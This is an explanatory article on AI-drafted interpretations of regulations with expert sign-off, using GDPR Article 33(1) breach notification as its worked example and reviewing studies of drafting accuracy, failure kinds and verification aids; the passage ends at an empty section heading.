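# AI-drafted interpretations of regulations with human expert sign-off

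## From legal text to a compliance specification

A compliance specification is the approved statement of what a system or process must do to obey a law. It can be written as structured prose, test scenarios or computer code. Until recently, people did all of the drafting, but some organisations now use large language models, programs that produce text from written instructions, for part of it. The model drafts a statement of what the law requires, and a human expert decides whether to adopt it.

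Much ordinary administration depends on specifications of this kind. A tax-software company needs one for every deduction its program calculates. Welfare agencies use them to decide who qualifies for food assistance, and banks use them to decide which transactions they must report. Any organisation that holds personal data needs one for incidents such as the theft of a laptop. The programmer or case worker who applies the specification seldom consults the law itself, so one misreading can affect every case the system handles.

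### Writing specifications by hand

In the older method, a subject-matter expert (the lawyer, tax specialist or policy official who knows the area of law) works out what the text requires. An engineer then turns the expert's explanation into software.

This arrangement works badly in US public benefits. According to Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a summary of experiments with food-assistance and Medicaid rules, agencies publish their policies in long PDFs scattered over many websites. When a policy changes, sometimes a policy team updates the eligibility system and sometimes a technology team or an outside vendor does. One state official called updating old code "a scramble". When the researchers wrote, no US government agency published its eligibility code as open source, so outsiders could not inspect how an agency had interpreted its rules.

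Rules as code, the practice of writing legal rules in a form a computer can execute, is one response. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines it as an "official version" of laws, regulations and other rules that computers can read and apply consistently. The full version would require a government to publish the legal text, a plain-language outline of its logic and the code together, all with the same standing. New Zealand has tried the approach, and in France a lawyer and a programmer rebuilt the government's code for housing benefits. Language models came into the field soon afterwards. In the summer of 2024, twelve teams from the US and Canada took part in a challenge to turn benefits policy into code with AI. Digital Government Hub hopes that, among other gains, people could review logic and code instead of programming it.

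A formalization restates a legal provision as explicit logical conditions or code. Software researchers spent years trying to produce formalizations, or at least the raw material for them, automatically. *Rethinking Legal Compliance Automation* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed these efforts. Some tools labelled the parts of a legal text and ran predefined rules over the labels. Building the labels and rules took long manual study, and each change in the law required more. Other tools trained a classifier to match sentences to the rules they satisfied, but the classifier could not distinguish partial from full compliance. If a rule required a description of a data breach, a contact person, the consequences and the remedies, the classifier could not mark a contract clause that promised only the description as partially compliant. None of the tools explained its verdicts.

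Most of them also analyzed one sentence at a time, although sentences in legal text often depend on other provisions. Hassani and colleagues give the example of a health-privacy clause that permits disclosure to a body meeting the requirements of "subsection (3)". Nobody can apply that clause without reading subsection (3). In their preliminary tests, on models from early 2024, moving from single sentences to whole paragraphs improved accuracy by as much as 40%.

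### Article 33(1) of the GDPR

A short provision, Article 33(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), shows where the difficulty lies. It applies to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must notify the supervisory authority, the public data protection regulator, of a personal data breach "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of it, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. A controller that notifies after the 72 hours must give reasons for the delay.

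An engineer could turn the 72-hour deadline in GDPR Article 33 into a countdown timer in an afternoon. One such timer, breach72's *GDPR Art. 33 · personal data breach*, is an anonymous browser calculator that adds 72 hours to the moment of awareness. But the user has to supply that moment, and determining it takes a lawyer.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that a controller is aware of a breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. If an outsider receives a customer's data by mistake and sends it to the controller with proof, the controller is aware at once. If the controller only suspects an intrusion, it may briefly investigate whether a breach has happened before it counts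 as aware. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank customer phones to report receiving someone else's statement, and the bank finishes a short investigation within 24 hours.

In *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, submitted during the consultation, Tavares asked the EDPB how short "short" is and called the term "aware" "a bit vague". An organisation that follows the guidance still has to define "short" as a number, and it has little room to choose a long period. In *5 key takeaways from the edpbs final guidelines*, on a companion set of EDPB examples, the law firm blog Wyrick warns controllers that they probably cannot delay reporting a breach by investigating, since notification need not wait for a full risk assessment.

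The choice affects the deadline. Suppose a monitoring system raises an alert at 09:00 on Monday, and at 07:00 on Tuesday the security team confirms that someone has copied customer records. The 72 hours end at 09:00 on Thursday if awareness began with the alert, or at 07:00 on Friday if it began with the confirmation. An edge case is a set of facts like this one, on which two readings of the same provision give different results.

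The 72 hours are an outer limit, and the duty to notify "without undue delay" applies from the start. Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, interprets the phrase as "without culpable hesitation". A controller that has everything it needs at hour ten and waits until hour seventy-one has met the 72-hour limit but may still have broken the law. "Where feasible" allows for later notification in some cases. The EDPB accepts that a controller may need longer if, for instance, it starts investigating one breach and keeps discovering similar ones with different causes. It also allows a controller to notify in phases, sending what it knows first and the rest later.

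Nobody can apply the exception for unlikely risk without looking at the facts. The EDPB contrasts a hospital that temporarily loses access to critical patient data with a media company that cannot send its newsletter for several hours because of a power cut. Both have lost access to personal data, but the hospital may have to cancel operations, while the newsletter's subscribers are unlikely to be harmed. Thomas Helbing adds that notification is the rule, and that a controller that does not notify must be able to demonstrate the absence of risk. Wrongly failing to notify can lead to fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

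Much of what the controller needs is outside Article 33(1). Article 4(12) defines a breach, which includes the loss of data as well as its theft. Article 55 determines which authority is competent, though for a cross-border breach the controller notifies a lead authority. Article 33(5) requires the controller to document breaches, including those it does not report. The calculator also flags, with a caveat, a 1971 EU regulation on time limits that may move a weekend deadline to the next working day. Article 33(1) does not mention that regulation, and whoever writes the specification must decide whether it affects a period counted in hours.

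The Board's guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU has final authority over what the GDPR means. The court's rulings can also influence the wording of the law. *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a Council of the EU note on negotiations over amending the GDPR, describes a proposed new article that would include the main elements of the court's SRB ruling on pseudonymised data, which is data with the direct identifiers removed. A specification therefore records the best reading available on a certain date, and two competent experts may encode the same provision differently even on the same date.

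### A specification for breach notification

Written out for a fictional company, a short specification for Article 33(1) could look like this:

| No. | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treat an incident as a personal data breach if it destroys, loses, alters or exposes personal data, or cuts off access to it. Exclude planned maintenance. | Article 4(12); EDPB guidance |
| 2 | Start the clock when the incident lead is reasonably certain that the incident has compromised personal data. Log the time. | Article 33(1), "aware"; EDPB guidance |
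| 3 | If the investigation has run for 24 hours without an answer, start the clock anyway. | Company's own choice |
| 4 | Notify as soon as the basic facts are available, and at most 72 consecutive hours after the clock starts, weekends included. Send missing details later. | Article 33(1); the treatment of weekends is a cautious choice |
| 5 | Do not notify if the privacy officer finds that a risk to people is unlikely. Record the breach and the reasoning. | Article 33(1), exception; Article 33(5) |
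| 6 | If the 72 hours have passed, notify all the same and give reasons for the delay. | Article 33(1), last sentence |
| 7 | Notify the competent national authority, or the lead authority if the breach crosses borders. | Article 55; EDPB guidance |

Test scenarios accompany the rules. For the Monday alert confirmed at 07:00 on Tuesday, the system should show a deadline of 07:00 on Friday. For the newsletter outage, it should create a record and send nothing. For the hospital, it should require a notification.

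Rule 3 deserves a second look because its 24-hour cap does not appear in Article 33(1), and the Board's bank example does not set a limit. Someone at the company chose the figure because staff need one. In the finished software, it would look the same as the 72-hour deadline, which the legislature chose.

### From draft to release

When a language model writes the first version of such a table, each entry is a candidate interpretation: a proposed reading of a legal provision, without force until an expert approves it. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person has to act before the machine's output takes effect. The work runs in this order:

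1. The model drafts. It needs the right legal text to work from, together with the definitions, cross-referenced articles and guidance. Jurisdiction is an easy thing to get wrong here. The British version of *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor* has almost the same wording as the EU's, but there the controller notifies "the Commissioner".
2. Checks run. Software can compare quotations with the official text, confirm that the cited articles exist, and run the test scenarios against any code.
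3. The expert reviews the draft against the law, settles open points such as the 24-hour cap, and corrects or rejects what is wrong.
4. A named person signs. Sign-off is the recorded act by which a named, authorised person adopts an interpretation and answers for it, under legal duties that vary with the profession and the country.
5. The organisation releases the rule, and engineers build from the approved version.
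6. The expert reviews the rule again when the law changes.

The last step matters now for Article 33(1), which may be amended. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the proposal would extend the deadline for notifying breaches to 96 hours and limit the duty to higher-risk incidents. In the Council, where the member states negotiate, successive drafts kept the 72-hour deadline until June 2026, when the presidency moved to 96. That month's draft mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would also remove the duty to notify unless a high risk is likely, though controllers would still have to document breaches. On 22 October 2026, White reported in *EU member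 states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed their position, but that talks with the Parliament could not begin until it had one of its own. The company's table therefore stays as it is for now.

If the amendments pass, changing the deadline from 72 to 96 hours will be easy. The Monday incident would then have a deadline of 07:00 on Saturday, so the weekend question would matter more. Rule 5 would need more than a new number because its default would reverse, a change an engineer would not find by searching the code for "72". The controller must currently notify unless a risk is unlikely, but under the Council's draft it would have to notify only if a high risk is likely. Breaches between those two thresholds would no longer require notification.

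### Drafting, searching and full automation

One alternative to this design is full automation, in which the machine's reading of the law takes effect without anyone approving it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system for raising welfare debts, as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale because legal controls were inadequate. Robodebt did not use a language model to interpret the law, so it is not evidence of how well models do so, but it does show how many people a wrong rule can affect when a system applies it automatically.

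An organisation can also use a model only to search. The model finds Article 33, the definition in Article 4(12) and the Board's guidelines, and the expert reads them and writes the specification. The model may miss a document, but the expert still has to form a view of what the law requires. An expert who receives a finished draft can skip that work, and may be tempted to if the draft reads well.

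Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It matters here because a draft can go wrong in two ways that need different kinds of checking. One is an error of commission, where the draft says something incorrect. Suppose the model writes that the 72-hour deadline runs from the moment the breach occurs. A company that discovers in March that someone copied its files in January would then have missed the deadline weeks before it knew about the breach. An expert who compares that line with Article 33(1) will see the mistake.

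An error of omission is a requirement that is missing from the draft. Suppose the model gets the clock, the deadline and the exception right but leaves out the duty to give reasons for a late notification. Every line in the draft is correct, so an expert who checks each one against its source will find nothing to change. The expert will notice the gap only by starting from the Article and looking for each of its requirements in the draft.

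## How the model drafts an interpretation and where drafts go wrong

The missing duty to give reasons could have dropped out of that draft at several points. A typical drafting system fetches the provision and the texts it depends on, splits it into conditions and exceptions, attaches a source to each part, writes the rule and generates test cases. Some systems do all of this in one long prompt, and others call the model once for each step. In both designs, a clause lost early will be missing from the finished draft unless someone rereads the law.

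### Drafting Article 33(1)

The GDPR appears many times in large models' training data, and they can usually recite Article 33(1), but nothing in the recalled text shows which version of the law it comes from. A well-designed system therefore gives the model the official text as of a stated date. While the Digital Omnibus is under negotiation, a web search for the breach notification deadline can return the proposed 96 hours as easily as the 72 hours in force.

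The model also needs the provision's context. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, used a model to draft rules from the Dutch Environment and Planning Act, and collected the context by following links between articles in the official files. For Article 33(1), that method would find only Article 55, the one other provision the paragraph names. It would miss the definition of a breach in Article 4(12) and the duty to keep records in Article 33(5). It would also miss Recital 85, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the GDPR's articles, under which the controller has to be able to demonstrate that a risk is unlikely.

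A model can search for related provisions by meaning. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes an experiment with Article 6 of the GDPR, which sets out when an organisation may process personal data. PROLEG is a programming language for legal rules and their exceptions. A customised ChatGPT-5 first had to list the recitals and other articles that bear on Article 6. For consent, it found the most directly relevant ones but missed Article 22 on automated decisions and Article 49 on sending data abroad, both of which have their own rules on explicit consent. The list also varied a little between runs on the same text.

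Benefits manuals pose the opposite problem because they contain too much text. Georgia's Medicaid manual is 1,193 pages long. Digital Government Hub cut policy manuals into chunks and gave the model only the chunks closest in meaning to its search queries, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model struggled to find the critical detail when the system retrieved many chunks, but retrieving only a few risked leaving out the right page.

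*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of splitting text when turning AI policies and US health-privacy rules into machine-readable form, and found that whole paragraphs worked best. Single sentences lost qualifiers found in neighbouring sentences, and overlapping groups of sentences produced the same rule several times. From each paragraph, the model fills in a form with separate fields for whom the rule covers, its conditions, its exceptions and what it requires. For Article 33(1), the form would list the controller, a personal data breach the controller has become aware of, the exception for unlikely risk, and the duty to notify with its two time standards. The last sentence of the paragraph needs its own form because the duty to give reasons has a different trigger.

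The system then ties each part to the words that support it and writes the rule. For Article 33(1), the result might look like this:

```
IF      the incident is a personal data breach            [Art. 4(12)]
UNLESS  the breach is unlikely to result in a risk        [Art. 33(1), "unless"]
THEN    the controller notifies the competent authority   [Art. 33(1); Art. 55]
        without undue delay and, where feasible,
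        within 72 hours of becoming aware                 [Art. 33(1)]

IF      the notification comes after the 72 hours
THEN    it includes reasons for the delay                 [Art. 33(1), last sentence]
```

No program can calculate "aware", "where feasible" or "unlikely", so a workable draft turns these terms into questions for a person, such as whether the privacy officer has found that a risk is unlikely. The draft also flags any question the sources don't settle, such as how long an investigation may last before the time limit starts.

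The test cases come last. The Monday incident is one. Others should test the boundaries, such as a notification sent at exactly 72 hours, another sent a minute later, or a breach whose risk nobody has assessed yet. The unassessed breach is especially useful because the controller has to notify by default. If the model had rewritten the exception as "notify if a risk is likely", the draft would handle the clear cases correctly and fail only on the unassessed breach.

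A test can catch a misreading only if its expected answer doesn't come from that same misreading. A model that has reversed an exception will probably write a test that expects the reversed result. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe a commercial system from their company, Aethis, in which subject-matter experts define the test cases and a drafted rule must pass them before anyone deploys it. Digital Government Hub had no expert-written test cases and had to judge its generated code by reading it.

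### How often drafts match expert-written rules

The Dutch government runs a website where people can check whether they need a permit, for instance to put up a wind turbine. The site uses decision models, which are linked tables of rules that experts wrote by hand from the Environment and Planning Act. Graus had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, write its own versions of 95 of these decision models from the underlying legal text and one worked example. The main measure was outcome equivalence, the share of inputs on which the draft and the official model reach the same decision.

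For 58 of the decision models, Graus could run every combination of inputs, 13,080 in all. On average, the drafts agreed with the official models only 51 to 53% of the time. In the 34 models that answer yes or no, the drafts agreed 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The other 24 sort an activity into outcomes such as "permit required" or "general rules apply", and there the drafts agreed 40 to 43% of the time. Most of those 24 were placeholders that always give the same answer. Without them, the higher figure rose to 57%.

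The drafts varied widely around these averages. Graus had the AI draft each decision model five times, with a different worked example each time. For a third of the decision models, the best of the five drafts matched the official version completely, and for half, it matched on at least 90% of inputs. So the AI could often do the task, but not reliably. An organisation writing a new specification has no official version to compare against, so it cannot tell which of its drafts is best.

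The test was hard because it gave rare combinations of facts the same weight as common ones and because Graus had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which may have reduced its accuracy somewhat.

A draft's structural similarity to the official model was a poor guide to its correctness. One draft on wind turbine noise closely resembled the official model but gave the same answer on only 30% of inputs. Another, on alarm systems, used two decision steps where the experts used nine, but gave the same answer every time. Much of the experts' model consisted of steps that pass a value along unchanged.

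Telling the model in advance which facts the rule takes in and which decisions it can produce helped most. With that list, the drafts came 37 to 54% closer in structure to the official models. Labelling the actors and actions in the legal text added much less. Without the list, the drafts had about one and a half times as many inputs as the experts had used. Graus copied the lists from the finished decision models, so the experiment measures the value of a correct list, which an expert starting from scratch may not write.

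For Article 33(1), the expert might list as inputs the moment of reasonable certainty, the privacy officer's finding on risk and the time of notification. The outputs might be "notify", "notify with reasons" and "record only". A model that uses only these inputs cannot start the clock at the first alert, because the time of the alert is not one of them. The expert has therefore decided when the clock starts, which is one of the hardest questions in the provision, before the model begins drafting.

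Digital Government Hub came to a similar view with an older model, GPT-4o. When its researchers asked the model for the rules in a policy manual without further guidance, the answers changed with the wording of the request. They got usable results only after they wrote a template by hand, with slots for items such as the income limit and the work requirement, and asked the model to fill it in.

The drafts look much better in other studies, where people graded them. Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025), in *From Law to Gherkin*, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 to turn 30 Canadian food-safety provisions into test scenarios, which produced 60 specifications. Ten students with a background in software testing graded 12 each, for a total of 120 assessments. They chose one of the top two grades for relevance in 95% of the assessments and for completeness in 94%.

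The students' written comments were less favourable, with 64 of the 105 pointing out a problem. One provision requires the words "Imported by" or "Imported for", in English and French, on certain foreign foods, but the draft had no scenario for those words. The students knew software but had no expert-written answer to check against, so they could grade a draft as clear and time-saving even if it left out something the law requires.

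Nair and Anish (2026), in *From Regulation to Requirements*, used GPT-5 to derive 1,091 software requirements from the GDPR and the EU's AI Act, and six requirements engineers scored them from 1 to 5 for completeness and correctness. The GDPR requirements averaged 4.60 for completeness and 3.74 for correctness, and the AI Act requirements scored slightly lower on both. None of the engineers had legal training, so the scores measure only whether a requirement matched the clause as a careful lay reader would understand it. The model also explained each requirement, and the engineers rated every explanation plausible, even for requirements they had marked as wrong.

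### Five kinds of failure

The errors in these studies fall into five kinds. Each could occur in a draft of Article 33(1):

| Kind of failure | What the draft would contain |
|---|---|
| Dropped clause | The 72-hour limit, without the duty to notify "without undue delay" |
| Added condition | A duty that covers only breaches affecting 500 people or more, a threshold from US health-privacy law |
| Flattened exception | "Notify if a risk is likely" in place of "notify unless a risk is unlikely" |
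| Outdated law | 72 hours after an amendment has changed the limit to 96 (or 96 hours before the amendment applies) |
| Invented authority | A 24-hour cap on investigations, with a citation to EDPB guidelines that set no such cap |

Models drop clauses in almost every study. Digital Government Hub examined GPT-4o's answers about food assistance in six states. With official manuals to work from, the model averaged more than 4 out of 5 for accuracy in every state, but no more than 3.2 for completeness in any. The two people who scored the answers were not experts in the states' policies, but the gap between the two measures is large.

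In the Article 6 experiment, the legal experts who reviewed the draft found that it covered the rules that consent must be free and that people can withdraw it. The draft left out the rule that a request for consent must use clear language and stand apart from other matters. Nair and Anish found a subtler omission in a requirement that the system "shall respect the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4". Every word has a basis in the GDPR, but an engineer cannot implement the requirement because the draft never states the conditions.

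The conditions a model adds are often reasonable, but the law does not contain them. One Canadian provision requires inspectors to determine the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20 °C. The model drafted a system that displays a warning and does not record a measurement at any other temperature. Both students who reviewed the draft objected, and one pointed out that the sensible reading is to adjust the volume by calculation. In the Article 6 draft, ChatGPT-5 excluded legal obligations under foreign law "without an EU legal mandate", a phrase with no basis in the relevant text.

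It can be hard to tell whether a condition in a draft adds to the regulation or interprets it. Article 6 of the GDPR permits processing to protect someone's "vital interests", and ChatGPT-5 limited these to interests essential for life or physical integrity. The reviewing experts counted this as an error because, in their view, property can also be a vital interest. But Recital 46 refers to an interest "essential for the life" of a person, so other lawyers might accept the model's reading.

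A draft flattens an exception when it keeps the exception but loses how it works. Georgia exempts some people from registering for work if they care for a young child or for someone who is incapacitated. GPT-4o's outline of the rule exempted every caretaker. The error arose when Digital Government Hub had the model work in three steps, summarising the policy, turning the summary into an outline and turning the outline into code. Each step lost information, and the final program did not run. A single detailed prompt with the policy text attached produced better code, though it still needed work.

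Chains of exceptions are harder still. Simpson and colleagues tested them with an invented law on spacecraft crews. A crew member needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt whatever their age or mission. As a formula, a person passes if

A or (B and not C) or D

where A stands for 500 hours with a licence, B for being 60 or over, C for an orbital mission and D for 1,000 hours. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence passes because of D. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person on every attempt, as though experience counted only for the old.

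Opus 4.6 decided 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly that month. Simpson and colleagues repeated each of the seven failures ten times and got no correct answers, so asking again and taking the majority answer would not have helped. A prompt that warned the model about exemptions cut wrongful rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals.

By April most of these failures had disappeared. Opus 4.6, with the same prompt and model name as before, decided 67 of 68 cases correctly, and the newer Opus 4.7 decided all 68 correctly. GPT-5.4 no longer made its two errors in a set of insurance cases, although Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse. The team then wrote 20 harder insurance cases. Opus 4.7 failed two, and GPT-5.4 failed one when it answered immediately and none when it reasoned first.

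These results need some caution because Aethis sells a system that competes with the approach it was testing, and because the models were deciding cases rather than drafting rules. A model might copy out a chain of exceptions correctly and still misapply it. The improvement is real, though, and it came without any announcement. An organisation that tests a model one month and relies on it the next may therefore find that its test results no longer apply.

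Whether a draft relies on outdated law depends more on the text the system gives the model than on how capable the model is. Digital Government Hub asked GPT-4o to fill in its food-assistance template from memory for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. The model got none of the income and asset limits right but did well on rules that are the same nationwide. When given retrieved policy text, it filled in nearly every category correctly in all three states. One of the exceptions was Georgia's certification period, which is how long a household's approval lasts. The relevant page was missing from the document collection, and the model gave a wrong answer instead of leaving the field blank.

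Guessing also produces false citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and looked up the court cases they cited. With GPT-3.5, about 25% of the citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference, so these figures exclude real cases cited for something they do not support.

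Newer models have improved most clearly at handling chains of exceptions. Invented citations are much rarer than in 2023, though their rate has not fallen steadily since 2024. The evidence on dropped clauses and added conditions comes from GPT-5 and older models, all of which now have successors. Current models probably make these errors less often, but it would be rash to assume that the rates are close to zero.

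### Checks before the expert sees the draft

Software can catch some of these errors before the draft reaches the expert. The simplest checks are looking up the cited articles and comparing quotations with the official text, and neither requires AI.

In the Aethis system, each passage of source material has a tag. The model cites the tags, and software traces each one back to a document, a section and a quotation. If the model cites nothing, or cites a tag that does not exist, the software attaches the passage closest in meaning. This fallback is risky because a rule that the model made up could reach the expert with a credible-looking citation. Leaving the field empty would show the expert that the model gave no valid source.

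A checker has to read the relevant passage, not just look up the source, to know whether the source supports the rule. The EDPB guidelines exist, and their bank example mentions 24 hours, but the passage sets no cap.

Liu and colleagues tested how well AI systems do this. They took excerpts from US appeal briefs written before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added case summaries that language models had written. The systems could search the web and a free database of court opinions. GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4%, which means that it flagged about 84 of every 100 errors. Its precision, the share of its flags that pointed to a real error, was only 40.8%. The F1 score combines the two measures and is high only when both are high:

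F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 has an F1 score of 55.0%. In a set of documents with 100 errors, it would raise about 207 flags, of which about 122 would be false alarms, and miss 16 errors. Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, running the newer Opus 4.8 model, had a recall of 62.8% and a precision of 76.1%, for an F1 score of 68.8%. On the same documents, it would raise only about 83 flags, 20 of them false, but miss 37 errors. Despite the difference in F1 scores, which tool is better depends on how the expert uses the flags. An expert who reads everything anyway may prefer Claude Code because it raises fewer false alarms, while one who relies on the flags needs GPT-5's higher recall.

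GPT-5 found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated content, but only 53% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Gaps in the data also caused false alarms. The free database had no entry for 132 of the genuine citations, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter of these as false, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged two thirds. EU legislation is free online in full, so a checker for Article 33(1) should raise fewer false alarms of this kind.

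A logic solver takes a set of formal conditions and works out whether they can all hold at once. Datla and colleagues use one to look for pairs of rules where one requires what the other forbids. Suppose a draft contains the exception for unlikely risk, worded as "do not notify", and another rule to notify every breach that involves children's data. Each looks sensible alone, but the solver would find that they clash when a breach involves children's data and a risk is unlikely. The expert could then decide which rule takes precedence. A solver can also compare several formalizations of one provision.

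A solver cannot check whether a rule is faithful to the law. A draft that starts the 72 hours at the moment of the breach can be consistent and still wrong. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their system uses a solver to apply the rules once someone has written them, and they guarantee only that it follows those rules exactly. It decided all 225 of their benchmark cases correctly, but the answer key came from the same rules the solver was running, so the score doesn't measure how well a model drafts.

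Paraphrase tests check whether a draft follows the meaning of the source or just its wording. The system makes small changes to the clause, has the model draft the rule again and compares the results. If "unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk" becomes "except where a risk is improbable", the rule should stay the same. If "unless" becomes "if", the rule should reverse. A draft that changes in the first case, or stays the same in the second, deserves a closer look. The tests won't catch a model that misreads the provision in the same way every time.

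The last common check is to have a second model judge the draft. Nair and Anish had GPT-5.4 score the requirements that their engineers had already scored, and compared the two rankings. The correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. GPT-5.4's scores were slightly higher than the engineers' on most measures. For example, it gave the GDPR requirements 3.81 for correctness, while the engineers gave them 3.74. These results make GPT-5.4 a fair substitute for those engineers. No lawyer scored the requirements, so we don't know whether it would agree with a data protection lawyer.

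Datla and colleagues also let a model repair whatever the judge flagged, and measured how similar the rules were to human-written ones on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-5-mini as the drafter, the repairs raised similarity from 0.54 to 0.56 for the requirements and from 0.91 to 0.93 for the exceptions, but lowered it slightly for the conditions. With the older GPT-4o-mini, the repairs lowered similarity from 0.40 to 0.27 for the requirements and from 0.87 to 0.79 for the exceptions. A model that rewrites the draft instead of only flagging problems can remove a correct exception, and an expert who receives only the repaired version has no way of knowing that the draft included it.

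## Showing the expert the evidence behind a draft

An expert who receives only the text of a draft has to repeat the research to check it, which can take as long as writing the specification from scratch. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI-supported legal work is valuable only if people can verify the results. A busy reviewer therefore needs the evidence along with the draft.

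The expert needs to see the exact source words that support each condition beside it. The draft also has to mark every interpretive choice, such as starting the 72 hours at reasonable certainty rather than at the first alert. And it should list the sources that the system searched without finding an answer. Otherwise the expert can't tell whether the law doesn't address a point, such as how long an investigation may last, or the system never looked. GPT-4o, for example, guessed Georgia's certification period because the relevant page was missing. If the draft had noted that the search found nothing, the reviewer would have known to check the manual.

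### Quotation before explanation

Some systems write a rule first, then search for a passage that resembles it to cite. As with the Aethis fallback, a made-up rule can end up with a real source beside it.

In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) have the model select its evidence before writing instead of after. The model first copies out the passages it will need, and software discards any that it can't find in the source documents. The model then groups the remaining passages and writes one sentence from each group, so every sentence comes with its source passages.

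The experiment compared this method with a model that cited whole documents as it wrote. The method cut the time people needed to check the citations from 47 to 22 seconds for news summaries and from 59 to 35 seconds for answers to questions. The share of sentences fully supported by their citations rose from 87.6% to 94.4% for the answers but fell from 89.3% to 79.9% for the summaries. The missing support was often right next to the quoted passage, so a reviewer should be able to see the surrounding text. The experiment did not include citations added after writing.

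Matching a quotation to the regulation's text proves only that the quotation is genuine. "Not later than 72 hours" appears word for word in Article 33(1) of the GDPR, but a draft that quotes only those words leaves out the duty to notify without undue delay just before them and the exception after them.

### The Stanford default-judgment experiment

Stanford researchers Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested this method on legal work and reported the results in May 2026 in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a US court can grant the plaintiff a default judgment without a trial. In California, a company that buys unpaid debts and sues over them must first meet a list of legal requirements. Court staff have a few minutes to check each case file, which averages 55 pages. The researchers audited 100 cases in which a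 California court had granted judgment. In 37, the company should have corrected errors first. In four, the amount should have been lower, and in another four the court should have refused judgment.

The team's Default Assistant runs on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each requirement, the model retrieves pages from the file and copies out the relevant quotes and tables. Software then looks for them in the original documents, restores the exact wording and discards any it can't find. The model uses the remaining evidence to write a recommendation of "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and a short explanation. Each citation links to the original page.

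Sixty-six law students took part in a four-hour session that began with 80 minutes of training. Each student then had up to 10 minutes for each of 12 randomly assigned cases. Everyone had the same files and checklist, but only one randomly chosen group saw the assistant's recommendations and citations. The researchers scored the students' decisions against labels decided by a majority vote of research assistants.

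With the assistant, average accuracy per requirement rose by 4.9 percentage points, from about 88% to 93%, which is a relative gain of 5.6%. Review time fell by 25.9%, from about 49 seconds per requirement to 36. Both differences are statistically significant. The results varied by requirement:

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
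| Last payment date, and lawsuit filed in time | 78% | 88% | 86% | 33% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 91% | 89% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% | 19% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 96% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Judgment request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 90% | 93% | 23% |

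Individually, only the first two accuracy gains are statistically significant, but all the time savings are significant except the 7% one. The students saved the most time where they had to search many pages for a single fact, and less on the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. For two requirements, the students with the assistant caught fewer of the real defects, though the numbers are small. They caught 16 of 24 instead of 18 for the debtor's address (recall fell from 75% to 67%) and 13 of 17 instead of 14 for the balance (82% to 76%). Accuracy on the address still rose because the students wrongly rejected only about 11 valid cases instead of 25. That could be a bad trade for a compliance specification, because a missed exception goes into the software, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of the expert's time.

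The judgment request had the opposite pattern. Students with the assistant caught 18 of 19 defects instead of 11 but also rejected about six more valid cases, so their accuracy stayed at 90%.

On four of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone, though only by one or two points, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. On the judgment request, the students would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation.

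The students were new to this work, and four hours is too short to show whether people come to over-rely on such a tool. They also had more time than court staff, who may have as little as four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

For specifications, a bigger limitation is that the students were checking facts against settled requirements. A reader can check in the file whether a sworn statement supports the alleged address, but Article 33(1) doesn't settle whether an automated alert makes a controller "aware" of a breach, so displaying its text can't answer that question. The experiment therefore supports verified quotation mainly for the parts of a draft that restate the law, such as the 72-hour limit.

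### Highlighting, summaries and visible choices

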